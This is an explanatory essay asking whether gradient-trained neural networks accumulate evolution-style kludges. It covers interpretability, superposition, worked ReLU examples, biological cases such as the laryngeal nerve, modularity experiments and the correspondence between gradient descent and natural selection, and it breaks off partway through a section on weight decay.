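# Do gradient-trained neural networks accumulate kludges the way evolution does?

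## What counts as a kludge in an organism or a neural network?

A kludge, or kluge, is a working solution that is needlessly complicated for its job because it grew by patching what was already there. The word comes from engineering, and Samuel Arbesman's definition, as IEEE-USA gives it, is a "cobbled together, inelegant, and sometimes needlessly complicated" solution to a problem. Biologists use the word too, since evolution can only modify bodies that already exist. In *Making Knowledge in Synthetic Biology* (2009), the philosopher Maureen O'Malley treats kludging as the link between biology, engineering and evolution. A familiar example is the nerve to the human voice box, which runs from the brain down into the chest, passes under a large artery and goes back up to the throat.

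Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image recognition and chatbots, also get their inner workings from a long series of small changes to whatever is already there. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Interpretability research tries to understand those mechanisms. Its chances of success, and the chances of changing one behaviour of a network without disturbing the rest, depend a good deal on whether the mechanisms are kludged like an organism's or tidy like a well-kept program.

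### How a network computes and learns

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as scores for "cat" and "dog". It is made of neurons arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's results as its input. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

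Most language models, which predict the next word of a text, are transformers. A transformer keeps a running sum for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. It starts as a list of numbers standing for the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention heads carry information from one token's sum to another's. Neurons work on one token at a time, and each can only add one fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Because layers only add to the sum, whatever an early layer puts there stays unless a later part of the network adds its negative.

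Training usually starts from random weights. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are; for a language model, it is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. Gradient descent calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight grew a little, then adjusts all the weights together in the direction that lowers the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) gives the rule as dx/dt = −α∇U(x), where x is the list of weights and biases, U is the loss, ∇U is its slope with respect to each of them, and α sets the speed. In practice, training proceeds in small steps, each using a fresh sample of data. Many training runs also include weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, so that only those that keep lowering the loss stay large.

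### Circuits, modules and crowded neurons

A single weight means little without the weights around it, so researchers mostly study groups. A circuit is a set of network parts and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced several circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In one of them, a car detector draws on detectors for wheels and windows. Researchers usually check such an explanation by ablation, which means switching a part off and seeing what the network can no longer do.

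A module is a part that does one job and can change or be removed with little effect on other jobs. If ablating a part of a network removes one ability and leaves the others nearly intact, that part is a module. The idea is older than modern networks. *Grounding cognition* traces it to Herbert Simon's view that natural and human-designed systems are nearly decomposable, with components forming larger systems that in turn form still larger ones.

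Neurons often make poor modules. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that it was detecting some subtle feature shared by cats and cars. Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things are called polysemantic. They make circuits hard to follow because a single connection between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 pairs of meanings.

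The leading hypothesis about why such neurons exist is superposition, in which networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five concepts into two numbers and then recover them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. This overlap caused interference, making one active concept look like a faint trace of others. Researchers dispute how much superposition occurs in full-size networks. Cammarata argues in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers misread the classic examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and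 Dunlap (2026) found neurons contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

### Four marks of a kludge

Something is a kludge if a simpler solution exists that would do the same job, and a history of patching is the reason it lacks that solution. Neither condition is apparent on the surface of a finished object, but researchers can look for four marks that such a history tends to leave: redundancy, entanglement, patching and leftovers. Each mark has its own test, and a network could fail one test and pass the rest.

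A system is redundant when several parts do the same job. Redundancy can be tested by ablating the parts singly and then together. If each removal alone does little but the joint removal destroys the ability, the parts back each other up. Redundancy alone does not make something a kludge, since a backup can be good design, as a spare tyre is. But in organisms, backups can become permanent for a bad reason. *Robustness and complexity* (2023) describes a ratchet in which a new layer of protection lets the parts beneath it decay. Evolution then cannot remove the protection, because the decayed parts would perform poorly without it.

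Entanglement means that separate functions are linked. It can be tested by ablating or altering one part and counting how many unrelated abilities suffer. *Engineering is evolution* contrasts a rocket, whose fuel and navigation system engineers can design independently, with living things, whose levels of organisation are so interconnected that a small mutation can affect many traits in complex ways.

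A patch is a part that exists to correct another part. Removing it should make the other part's error appear in the output, but if the faulty part is removed too, the patch's absence should make no difference. Transformers offer many opportunities for patches because layers add their outputs to a running sum, and a later layer can subtract what an earlier one added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints of neurons and heads that read something out of the sum and write back its negative. They guessed that these parts may be clearing space, which is short because a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the sum has numbers. Subtraction alone therefore doesn't show that a part is a patch, since it may be clearing output that has already been used rather than correcting an error.

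Leftovers are structures that were useful earlier in evolution or training but no longer are. To identify one in a neural network, researchers have to show by ablation that the part does nothing now, and use a copy of the network saved earlier in training to show that it once did something. Without the earlier copy, they can't tell whether an idle part is a leftover or a group of random starting weights that never became useful.

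### One function, three networks

The absolute value of a number is its size without its sign, so the absolute value of 4 is 4 and that of −3 is 3. A network can compute it with two relu neurons, one for each side of zero:

|x| = relu(x) + relu(−x)

That is the clean version. A duplicated version, 0.5 relu(x) + 0.5 relu(x) + relu(−x), splits the positive side between two identical neurons. A patched version, 1.5 relu(x) − 0.5 relu(x) + relu(−x), overshoots on the positive side and then subtracts the excess. The table shows the outputs of all three versions for two inputs, and their outputs for the input 4 after a neuron is ablated.

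| Version | Output for x = 4 | Output for x = −3 | x = 4, first neuron off | x = 4, second neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Duplicated | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Patched | 4 | 3 | −2 | 6 |

The first two columns of results agree, and they would agree for any other number, so testing outputs cannot tell the three networks apart. Ablation can, because removing either twin in the duplicated version loses half of the pair's contribution, while removing the correcting neuron in the patched version makes the output jump to 6. Weight decay penalises the patched version most and adds little or no extra penalty for the duplication.

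The other two marks fit into the same example. Add a neuron relu(x − 7) whose result the network multiplies by zero, and nothing changes for any x; if the multiplier was once something else and the neuron helped, it is a leftover. Entanglement needs a second job, so suppose the network must report both |x| and |y|. Four neurons suffice, two for each. But a network could also get there through the sum and the difference of its inputs:

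|x| = ½[relu(x + y) − relu(−x − y) + relu(x − y) − relu(y − x)] + 2 relu(−x)

The bracket equals 2x for any y, so half of it is x, and the last term flips the sign when x is negative. The formula for |y| uses the same four neurons in its bracket, with two signs changed, and adds 2 relu(−y). Both formulas always give the correct answer, but ablating one shared neuron can make both wrong. When x = 3 and y = −1, for example, ablating relu(x + y) changes the output for |x| from 3 to 2 and the output for |y| from 1 to 0.

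The same is true of functions other than the absolute value. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) gives a complete set of rules for rewriting one relu network as another that computes the same function, except in some degenerate cases. One of its examples replaces a single neuron with three and a constant: relu(2x) = relu(2x − 1) − relu(1 − 2x) + relu(−2x) + 1. Another includes an unnecessary computation, since the two-layer expression relu(1 − relu(1 − x)) equals x for x between 0 and 1. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that when a function depends on only some of a network's weights, the rest can vary freely without changing it. Good behaviour on every test is therefore no evidence of whether a network is clean or messy inside.

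### By-products, reuse and plain difficulty

Gradient descent can find the clean solution when a network has enough neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network with six neurons was trained to output the absolute values of three inputs, and it learned to use one neuron for each input's positive values and another for its negative values.

In a more crowded network, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that two inputs share. In the weights they use as an illustration, a neuron shared by inputs a and b computes relu(2a − ½b), then sends half its value to the output for a and twice its value to the output for b. When a is 0 and b is −1, the output for b correctly gets 1, but the output for a wrongly gets ¼. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output for b wrongly gets 4, a serious error. A second neuron corrects this by subtracting enough from that output, in just those cases, to bring the total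 below zero, which a final relu turns into 0.

The stray 4 is a spandrel, a by-product of something else that training never favoured for its own sake. (Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin brought the word into biology in 1979 from architecture, where it means the roughly triangular space beside an arch.) The second neuron is a patch, because training favoured it for cancelling the error. Spandrels can be harmful. As superposition set in, related toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Still, a by-product adds no extra parts and often can be removed only by giving up whatever it came with, whereas a kludge has a simpler replacement.

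A reused part is not necessarily a kludge either, because it may do its new job very well. Feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later became essential to flight, according to *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology*.

A mechanism also isn't a kludge just because people find it complicated or hard to understand. Some tasks require many parts, and a network that has to tell a hundred breeds of dog apart will need a lot of them. Other mechanisms seem complicated only until someone finds the right description. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, but these turned out to be a simple way of finding the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. *mSphere of Influence* describes engineers who used artificial evolution to produce an oscillator,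 got a circuit they could not understand, and resorted to unplugging components at random. Evolution had produced a radio that picked up oscillations from a nearby computer, and once the engineers realized this, they quickly found all the parts of a radio in the circuit.

"Needlessly" is the hardest word in the definition to apply. Computing absolute values cleanly takes two neurons per input, or two hundred for a hundred inputs. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with only forty neurons for a hundred inputs. With so few, the best available solution may be to share neurons and suppress the worst of the interference, in which case the patch is needed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that polysemantic neurons are "not necessarily a training failure". Anyone who calls a mechanism a kludge therefore has to say what resources the simpler alternative would have had.

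To identify a kludge, one also has to know what the system was selected or trained to do. In a living cell, a gene that seems idle may serve a purpose biologists have yet to discover. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* avoided this problem by evolving simulated organisms under selection criteria the researchers had set. Many of the organisms still became excessively complex, often with a large number of nonessential genes, and hidden selective pressure could not be the reason. Trained networks offer much the same advantage, because researchers specify the loss. The advantage is smaller for a large language model, because its training data are so varied that a part that looks idle in every test may matter for some rare kind of text.

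## Why does evolution leave kludges, and when does it build modules?

Natural selection can only favour changes that help now. Mutations alter organisms at random, and variants that leave more offspring become more common, so every living organism descends from ancestors that all worked well enough to reproduce. A simpler design may exist, but selection won't reach it if every route passes through organisms that would die or breed poorly.

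### Tinkering with existing parts

*Evolution and Tinkering* (Jacob, 1977) compares natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something workable from whatever is lying around, rather than to an engineer who works from a plan with materials made for the job. One of Jacob's examples is the lung. In his account, it began in freshwater fish that lived in stagnant pools and swallowed air, absorbing some of the oxygen through the wall of the gullet. A larger surface absorbed more, so selection favoured pouches in the gullet, which were useful to the fish at every stage as they grew into lungs.

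Jacob found the same pattern in molecules. Blood clotting, inflammation and one branch of the immune system each depend on a chain of about ten proteins, in which each protein activates the next by cutting it. Fragments from one chain can also switch on steps in another. He suggested that some proteins happened to exist already and became a source of useful fragments as new functions evolved. These links between chains are entanglement, one of the four marks, although Jacob didn't show that a simpler arrangement would clot blood equally well.

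The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which reaches the voice box by way of the chest, is a stronger case. According to *A monument of inefficiency* (Wedel, 2012), the nerve forms early in the embryo, behind the arteries near the heart, before the neck has separated the heart from the head. As the neck develops, the heart moves down into the chest and pulls the nerve with it. McGill University puts the detour at about 10 cm in humans. In the tallest giraffes, whose necks reach 2.4 metres, the whole path from brain to voice box approaches 5 metres. The dinosaur *Supersaurus*, with a neck of at least 14 metres, probably needed nerve cells more than 28 metres long.

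Evolution can easily lengthen a nerve a little, but it can't easily move the nerve to the other side of an artery. The rare people who have a direct nerve also have other unusual anatomy. In fewer than 1% of people, the right nerve is direct because the artery to the right arm grew in an abnormal place and never pulled the nerve down. The left nerve is direct in 0.04% of people, all of whom have internal organs in a mirror image of the usual layout. Nobody has a direct nerve on both sides, and no known four-limbed species has evolved one. Wedel concludes that the route is too deeply entrenched in development for a viable alternative to have evolved.

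The nerve therefore meets both conditions for a kludge. A simpler solution exists, since another nerve, the superior laryngeal, takes a much more direct path from the brain to the same organ, and the history of the embryo explains why the recurrent nerve doesn't. Giraffes have something like a patch for this, because the nerve's fibres are thicker and better insulated, so signals travel faster and make up for some of the extra distance. The nerve also sends branches to the gullet and windpipe, as Wedel has pointed out, so parts of the route would be needed anyway, but that doesn't explain why the fibres bound for the voice box go under an artery and back.

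### Is the backwards retina a mistake?

The case is much weaker for another famous "bad design", the vertebrate eye. Its light-detecting cells sit behind a layer of nerve cells and point away from the light. In the octopus eye, which otherwise works in almost the same way, they point towards it. Jacob used the two eyes to illustrate how tinkerers with different materials arrive at different solutions, and many biologists have gone further and called the vertebrate arrangement a flaw.

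In *Is our retina really upside down?*, Baden and Nilsson (2022) argue that the inverted retina has notable benefits, which evolution might never have exploited if the eye had started out the other way round. Some of the evidence that the layout works well comes from optics. SPIE's *Light propagation explains our inverted retina* describes funnel-shaped support cells, called Müller cells, that run through the nerve layers to the light detectors. Each connects to one cone, used for colour vision, and a few rods, which work in dim light. In a Scientific American article, a researcher describes passing light of 27 colours through guinea pig retinas while scanning them in three dimensions. The light gathered into columns that ran down through the tissue instead of scattering evenly.

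These results show that the nerve layer does less harm than its position suggests. The layout could still be worse than the alternative, because a good patch for a bad layout would produce the same measurements. Lents (2023), in *Is nocturnal eye shine an adaptation for the backwards retina*, agrees that vertebrate eyes are more advanced in many ways than those of octopuses and their relatives, but still argues that the vertebrate design is flawed. The two kinds of eye differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of the layout.

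*A possible origin of the inverted vertebrate retina revealed by physical modeling* (Oomens, 2024) explores whether the inverted retina followed unavoidably from the way the eye took shape. If it did, the inversion is a product of the eye's history, whether or not it's a handicap. Calling it a kludge also requires showing that a simpler eye would see just as well.

### By-products

Some features have no function. The four spandrels beneath the dome of St Mark's in Venice are there only because the dome rests on arches, but each holds a mosaic of an evangelist. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor could think the architect planned the dome around them. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their fellow biologists of making the same mistake about organisms by habitually dividing an animal into traits and then inventing a use for each.

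Their best biological example comes from the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher. A pattern of slanting or V-shaped lines recurs on the shells of molluscs, as ridges, grooves or bands of colour. Often it can't have a use, because some of the coloured clams live buried in sediment and others have an outer skin thick enough to hide the colours. Seilacher thought the pattern probably came from the way the shell-making tissue grows. In a few species it does have a use. One flattened clam has translucent triangles in its otherwise opaque shell, which let light reach the algae living inside it.

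Seilacher told the two situations apart by how much the pattern varied from one animal to another. It varied much less where it appeared to be useful, presumably because selection had been removing the poor versions.

Biologists don't always look for such evidence. Gould and Lewontin describe an experiment in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The resident males attacked the dummy and their own mates less each time. Barash interpreted this decline as an adaptation against being cheated on, since the danger passes once the eggs are laid. But the males might have learned that the dummy wasn't a real bird. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, they found no such behaviour, and then proposed a new adaptive explanation for the difference.

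In *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, a parody with a serious argument, Queller (1995) admits that biologists in the 1970s sometimes published adaptive hypotheses well ahead of the evidence. He replies that the hypotheses are testable, that testing takes time, and that many have held up. He also notes that in a large share of the papers citing Gould and Lewontin, researchers consider a non-adaptive explanation, give reasons why it fails in their case, and settle on an adaptive one. This is a good defence of adaptation as a first guess, but it doesn't support an adaptive explanation that nobody has tested against the possibility of a by-product, and the bluebird story had not been tested that way.

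### Complexity that builds up by chance

Selection also often fails to spread helpful mutations or remove harmful ones. According to the formula Gould and Lewontin give, a mutation that raises an organism's success by 1% has only about a 2% chance of ever spreading through the population, because most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. Harmful mutations can spread by chance, and often do when the harm is no larger than about one divided by the population size. In a population of 1,000, for example, selection has almost no effect on a disadvantage of 0.1%. Biologists call such random change drift.

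Drift can make an organism more complicated without making it better. The theory of how this happens, constructive neutral evolution, grew out of work in the 1990s by Michael Gray, Arlin Stoltzfus, Ford Doolittle and others at Dalhousie University. *Robustness and complexity*, by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank, describes the theory's first example, RNA editing.

Cells copy DNA into RNA and then read the RNA to build proteins. Each A in the DNA produces a U in the RNA, and each G produces a C. If a protein needs a U at some position, the DNA must have an A there, and a mutation to G would usually damage the protein. Now suppose the cell acquires a process that changes the C to a U in the RNA before the protein is made. Either DNA letter then works, so mutations from A to G no longer matter, and some of them spread by chance. After that the cell can't lose the editing process, because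 genes with those mutations would produce the wrong proteins.

The cell now needs an extra step to make the same proteins as before. Editing patches errors that could accumulate only because it was already there. This closely fits the definition of a kludge, since the simpler solution is a genome with the right letters and no editing.

The protein Hsp90, which helps other proteins fold, allows a similar build-up. Mutations that would otherwise cause misfolding do little harm in its presence, so they accumulate, and removing Hsp90 then exposes them. Susan Lindquist, who studied Hsp90, stressed that some of these hidden mutations may turn out to be useful if the environment changes. Constructive neutral evolution doesn't rule that out, but it can explain why the organism now depends on Hsp90 without assuming any benefit.

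### Protection that lets parts decay

In a related ratchet, which Frank calls the "paradox of robustness", new protection lets older parts decay. He imagines the human body gaining another defence against cancer, such as a new way of making damaged cells kill themselves. A fault in an older defence would then do less harm, so mutations that weakened the older defences would spread more easily. Eventually the body would need the new defence just to stay as safe as before.

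The logic is persuasive, but Frank concedes that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because a biologist would have to identify when the protection arose and then trace the decline of the parts it protects. His clearest case comes from computer storage. Drives were once expensive partly because they had to be reliable. Engineers then learned to spread partly redundant copies of data over an array of cheap disks, with a controller that rebuilds the contents of any disk that fails. Since one failure no longer matters much, designers now choose disks that fail more often and cost less.

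Designers had a reason to prefer worse disks, because reliability costs money, so the decline wasn't due to drift. In organisms, the equivalent of that expense is the energy and material that a better part would take. The example leaves out half of the theory, which is that an organism that has come to rely on such protection can't scrap it and start again, as engineers can with the array.

Frank suspects that repeated rounds of protection and decay have left genomes "overwired". Many separate influences control a typical gene, including proteins that bind beside it, distant stretches of DNA, chemical tags and several kinds of RNA. He argues that no engineer would design a control system so hard to understand and adjust. His conclusion about genomes is weaker than the argument behind it, because dense wiring could have other causes.

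Protection can also separate one level of an organism from another. Almost all cells power themselves with the same molecule, ATP. Some microbes make it by consuming methane and others need sugar, but the machinery that runs on ATP can stay the same. That machinery can also change without disturbing how the cell makes ATP. Because a layer that tolerates sloppy parts can keep changes on one side from disturbing the other, it can also be the boundary between two modules.

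### Why modules need an explanation

Organisms are full of modules. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (2024) gives the examples of eyes, hearts and livers, which often change little between species within a class such as the mammals. Yet simulated evolution usually fails to produce modules. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009) explains that non-modular solutions vastly outnumber modular ones and usually perform better. Even a design that starts out modular rapidly loses its modules in simulation, because so many possible changes link one module to another that at least one of them almost always improves performance.

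Modules make later adaptation easier, but selection acts on the organisms alive now, so it can favor modules for this long-term advantage only indirectly. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) doubt that such indirect selection is strong enough to explain all the modularity in nature.

### Goals that change but share parts

The leading explanation they discuss comes from Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon, who in 2005 evolved small simulated networks on logic and pattern-recognition tasks. In one task, a network receives eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and certain patterns on each side count as objects. One goal is to report whether both sides contain an object, and another is to report whether either side does. Both goals require the network to recognise left and right objects, and only the last step differs.

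Under a fixed goal, the networks evolved no clear modules and were slow to adapt to a new goal. When the goal kept switching between problems that shared sub-problems, they became modular and adapted quickly. A network with separate left and right detectors can meet the new goal by changing how it combines their outputs, while a network without that separation has to change much more. Frequent switching makes modules an advantage within a few generations instead of only in the long run.

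Bacteria whose environments change more often tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence from nature that changing environments favor modularity. But according to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (2015), the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) simulated the gene networks of hosts and parasites evolving against each other. The hosts' targets alternated, but modularity didn't increase under any settings the researchers tried. Nobody knows how many natural environments change in the way the effect requires.

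### Connections that cost something

Clune and colleagues tested a simpler idea, that selection for fewer and shorter connections may produce modules as a by-product, even when the goal stays the same. Connections in a brain take material to build and energy to run, and longer ones delay signals.

They used the eight-pixel task with the goal fixed at "objects on both sides". Each run began with 1,000 random networks and lasted 25,000 generations, with random mutations that added, removed or adjusted connections. In 50 runs, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network classified correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths, but this sum affected selection only a quarter of the time.

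The modularity score below compares the number of connections inside groups of neurons with the number expected by chance. The generation counts come from a follow-up that started with perfect networks and then switched the goal.

| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
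| Runs that separated left inputs from right | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

Penalizing connections made the networks better at the task as well as more modular. The researchers needed 110 runs with the penalty to get 50 perfect networks for the "both sides" goal, and 320 runs without it. A search of the possible designs helped to explain this. Perfect networks exist at many levels of wiring and modularity, so selecting for performance alone does little to move a population towards the modular ones. But the perfect networks with the least wiring are modular, so penalizing connections pushes the population towards them.

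Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length had much the same effect. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not, so a bias towards deletion was not enough without selection against connections. With the penalty, a fixed goal produced about as much modularity as Kashtan and Alon's switching goals did at the most effective switching rate, and combining the penalty with switching goals produced more.

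The networks were tiny, with at most fourteen neurons between input and output, and the main task splits cleanly into two parts. On a task that required information from all eight pixels at once, a connection cost still raised modularity, but to a lower level than on the main task. The experiments show that a connection cost can produce modules, but not how much of the modularity in real organisms it explains. They also show that a by-product can be orderly. Clune and colleagues write that it is tempting to call modularity produced this way a spandrel, although selection may later preserve it because it speeds up adaptation.

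### Conditions to check

Each of these mechanisms depends on conditions that another process, such as gradient descent, might or might not meet.

| Mechanism | What it tends to leave | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | Detours and patches | Change proceeds by small steps from the existing design; each intermediate has to work; no series of such steps leads to the simpler design |
| By-products | Spandrels | Parts are linked, so favouring one feature alters another; selection against the side effect is weak or absent |
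| Constructive neutral evolution | Extra parts that have become indispensable | One part hides errors in others; equally good variants can drift; selection against the extra part is weak while it is still dispensable |
| Paradox of robustness | Poor parts under layers of protection | New protection is added above old parts; good parts cost more than poor ones, or random damage degrades them; the system can't redesign both levels at once |
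| Changing goals | Modules | Goals share sub-goals; they change at a suitable rate; the network can recombine its solutions |
| Connection costs | Modules | Extra connections carry a real penalty; cheap solutions that perform well are also modular |

A penalty on extra parts is much more effective against some kludges than others. It can stop an RNA-editing process from becoming established, but only if it acts before the genome depends on editing. It does little to remove a detour. A giraffe already uses energy to grow and maintain five metres of nerve, yet the nerve still runs under the artery.

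## Does gradient descent face the same pressures as evolution?

Natural selection can be nearly equivalent to gradient descent, even though it works on random mutations while gradient descent calculates how to change each weight. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* analyses a simple evolutionary training method that adds a small random number to every weight in a network, keeps the new version if its loss is no higher, and otherwise goes back to the old one. In the limit of very small mutations, this method is equivalent to gradient descent with added random noise.

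### How mutation and selection follow the slope

A tiny mutation changes the loss according to how far it moves the weights up or down the slope. Any sideways movement makes almost no difference. Selection rejects the half of all mutations that go uphill, and the sideways movements of the rest cancel out on average, which leaves a movement straight downhill. If σ is the typical size of the random numbers, the average change per attempted mutation is

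−(σ/√(2π)) ∇U(x)/|∇U(x)|

where ∇U(x) is again the slope of the loss. Dividing by the size of the slope gives steps the same average length on steep and gentle ground. If selection sometimes keeps a harmful mutation too, with a probability that falls as the harm grows, the division disappears and the average follows the ordinary rule for gradient descent.

The proof assumes that the loss varies smoothly with the weights, that all the weights mutate at once by independent amounts drawn from a bell curve, and that the mutations are vanishingly small. It holds for any network architecture and requires only one network that keeps mutating, not a population. The researchers also tested the claim on a network with 7,489 weights and biases, which learned to reproduce a sine wave. Single evolutionary runs scattered around the network that gradient descent produced, but the average of many runs matched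 it almost exactly.

Even in a large network, blind mutation may be only tens of times slower than gradient descent. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, estimates that it is slower by a factor of 2π(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)/λmax, where each λ is the curvature of the loss in one direction and λmax is the largest. If the loss curved equally in all directions, the factor would grow in proportion to the number of weights, but in real networks the loss is nearly flat in most directions and curves sharply in a few. If the curvatures fall off as fast as the steepest decline Whitelam cites for neural networks, the factor levels off at about 25, however large the network. Whitelam calls this a scaling argument rather than a proof, because real losses needn't have the fixed, bowl-like shape it assumes.

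Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, calls the earlier result "scientifically inert" for biologists, because its rule for accepting mutations comes from the physics of heat. But Grimmer thinks the likeness is real, and finds it in biology's own mathematics. According to an equation by Russell Lande, a population's average traits z̄ change by

Δz̄ = G∇ln W̄

where W̄ is average reproductive success and G describes the population's genetic variation. The population climbs the slope of success, and climbs faster in directions in which its members vary more. Grimmer derives several common training methods, including gradient descent on random samples of data, from a model of this kind by adding a suitable form of genetic drift. The derivation covers only asexual populations.

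Both processes therefore share the main condition for tinkering, that each new version differs only slightly from one that already works. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) finds that, under certain conditions, a population with little variation can't leave the region around its nearest peak, even if a higher peak exists. Gradient descent may be even more confined. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) points out that evolution can imitate gradient descent but gradient descent can't fully imitate evolution, because large mutations can reach places that the local slope doesn't lead toward.

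### What organisms have and networks lack

Training updates a network's first and last layers in the same step, so it can keep making small changes to the early layers while the later ones adjust. A large change to an early layer would still ruin whatever depends on it. In an organism, a change early in development can upset much of what follows, which is why the laryngeal nerve can't easily move to the other side of its artery. A network doesn't have to repeat its training each time it runs, because training directly changes the weights it runs on.

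Gradient descent also lacks recombination, which *Genes did misalignment first* names as its biggest difference from natural selection. Sexual reproduction keeps putting genes into new combinations, so a gene that works only alongside one particular other gene will often end up without it. A network's weights stay together throughout training, so they can come to depend heavily on each other's peculiarities. This could make networks more entangled than organisms.

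Evolution and gradient descent also affect unused parts differently. Mutations keep damaging a gene that selection no longer protects, but gradient descent doesn't change a weight that has no effect on the loss, because its gradient is zero. Without weight decay or some other disturbance, an unused part of a network could survive intact for the rest of training.

The goal is also usually fixed, at least within one stage of training, so networks mostly don't face the changing goals that produced modules in Kashtan and Alon's simulations.

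Some people reject the comparison altogether. CuriousApe11 (2023) argues in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* that evolution shaped the brain's architecture and its learning rules, whereas people choose a network's architecture and gradient descent is only its learning rule. On this view, training resembles learning within a lifetime. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, likewise compare training to an organism's development, and compare evolution to the way researchers revise and pass on their algorithms. This difference between training and evolution is a good reason not to assume that networks will share the other properties of evolved creatures, but it matters less for kludges, which can arise in any process that builds a working structure through small changes.

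### Two parts that have to match

A thought experiment well known among AI safety researchers is meant to show that gradient descent can make coordinated changes that mutation can't. A network contains two identical submodules and a part that compares their outputs. This part passes on the shared value if the outputs agree and produces nonsense if they differ. A random mutation will almost never change both submodules in the same way, so selection rejects nearly every change and the submodules stay as they are. Gradient descent supposedly changes both together, because that reduces the loss fastest.

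The argument doesn't work if the slightest disagreement ruins the output, because the loss then has a sudden jump instead of a slope. A smooth version is easier to test. Let the submodules be two numbers, u and v, which should both reach a target t, and let K set the penalty for disagreement:

loss = ((u + v)/2 − t)² + K(u − v)²

When u and v are equal, the loss has the same slope, u − t, with respect to each, so gradient descent moves them together. If both start at 0 and the target t is 1, one step with a learning rate of 1 moves both exactly to the target.

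That success depends on u and v matching exactly. With K = 1,000, the same step multiplies any difference between them by −3,999, so a mismatch of one millionth grows to 0.004 after one step and to 16 after two. In a real network, such a mismatch could come from rounding errors or from submodules whose weights have to follow a curved path to stay in agreement. The difference shrinks only if the learning rate is below 1/2,000, and at 1/4,000 it takes about 9,200 steps to make the error ten times smaller.

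Mutation isn't stuck either. According to Whitelam's analysis, mutations follow the slope as long as their size, multiplied by the sharpest curvature, is much smaller than the slope, which here means mutations well below 0.00035. Most larger ones fail, as the thought experiment predicts. By the formula for the slowdown, mutation of the best size is about six times slower than gradient descent for one pair of numbers, and about 6,300 times slower for a thousand pairs that each have to match. Gradient descent's advantage is therefore in speed, and it grows with the number of parts that have to change together. It also depends partly on how small mutations can be, and a changed letter of DNA can't always have an arbitrarily small effect.

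Organisms also have a way to change parts that depend on each other. Kaznatcheev and Kording imagine a body and a heart that must fit each other, so that a mutation changing only one would be fatal. If the two exchange signals as they grow, the heart can adapt to a changed body without a second mutation. Blood vessels work like this. They grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, and the genome doesn't specify each vessel.

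Mutation does better than gradient descent in another simple case. Suppose a network outputs the product uv, the target is 1, and u and v both start at 0. Changing either number alone has no effect, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent never moves. Half of all small mutations that change both numbers give them the same sign, and all of these improve the output. Random starting weights make it unlikely that a network would start at exactly such a point, but the example shows that gradient descent can't find a pair of changes when neither has any effect without the other.

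### What weight decay does to redundancy

Evolution often fails to remove parts that barely reduce fitness. Weight decay, by contrast, penalizes every weight, and for the absolute-value networks we can work out exactly what it removes.

A relu neuron with input weight a and output weight w contributes w·relu(ax). If a is positive, this equals aw·relu(x), so only the product p = aw matters to the output. Doubling a and halving w changes nothing. Weight decay, however, charges for a² + w². A square is never negative, so

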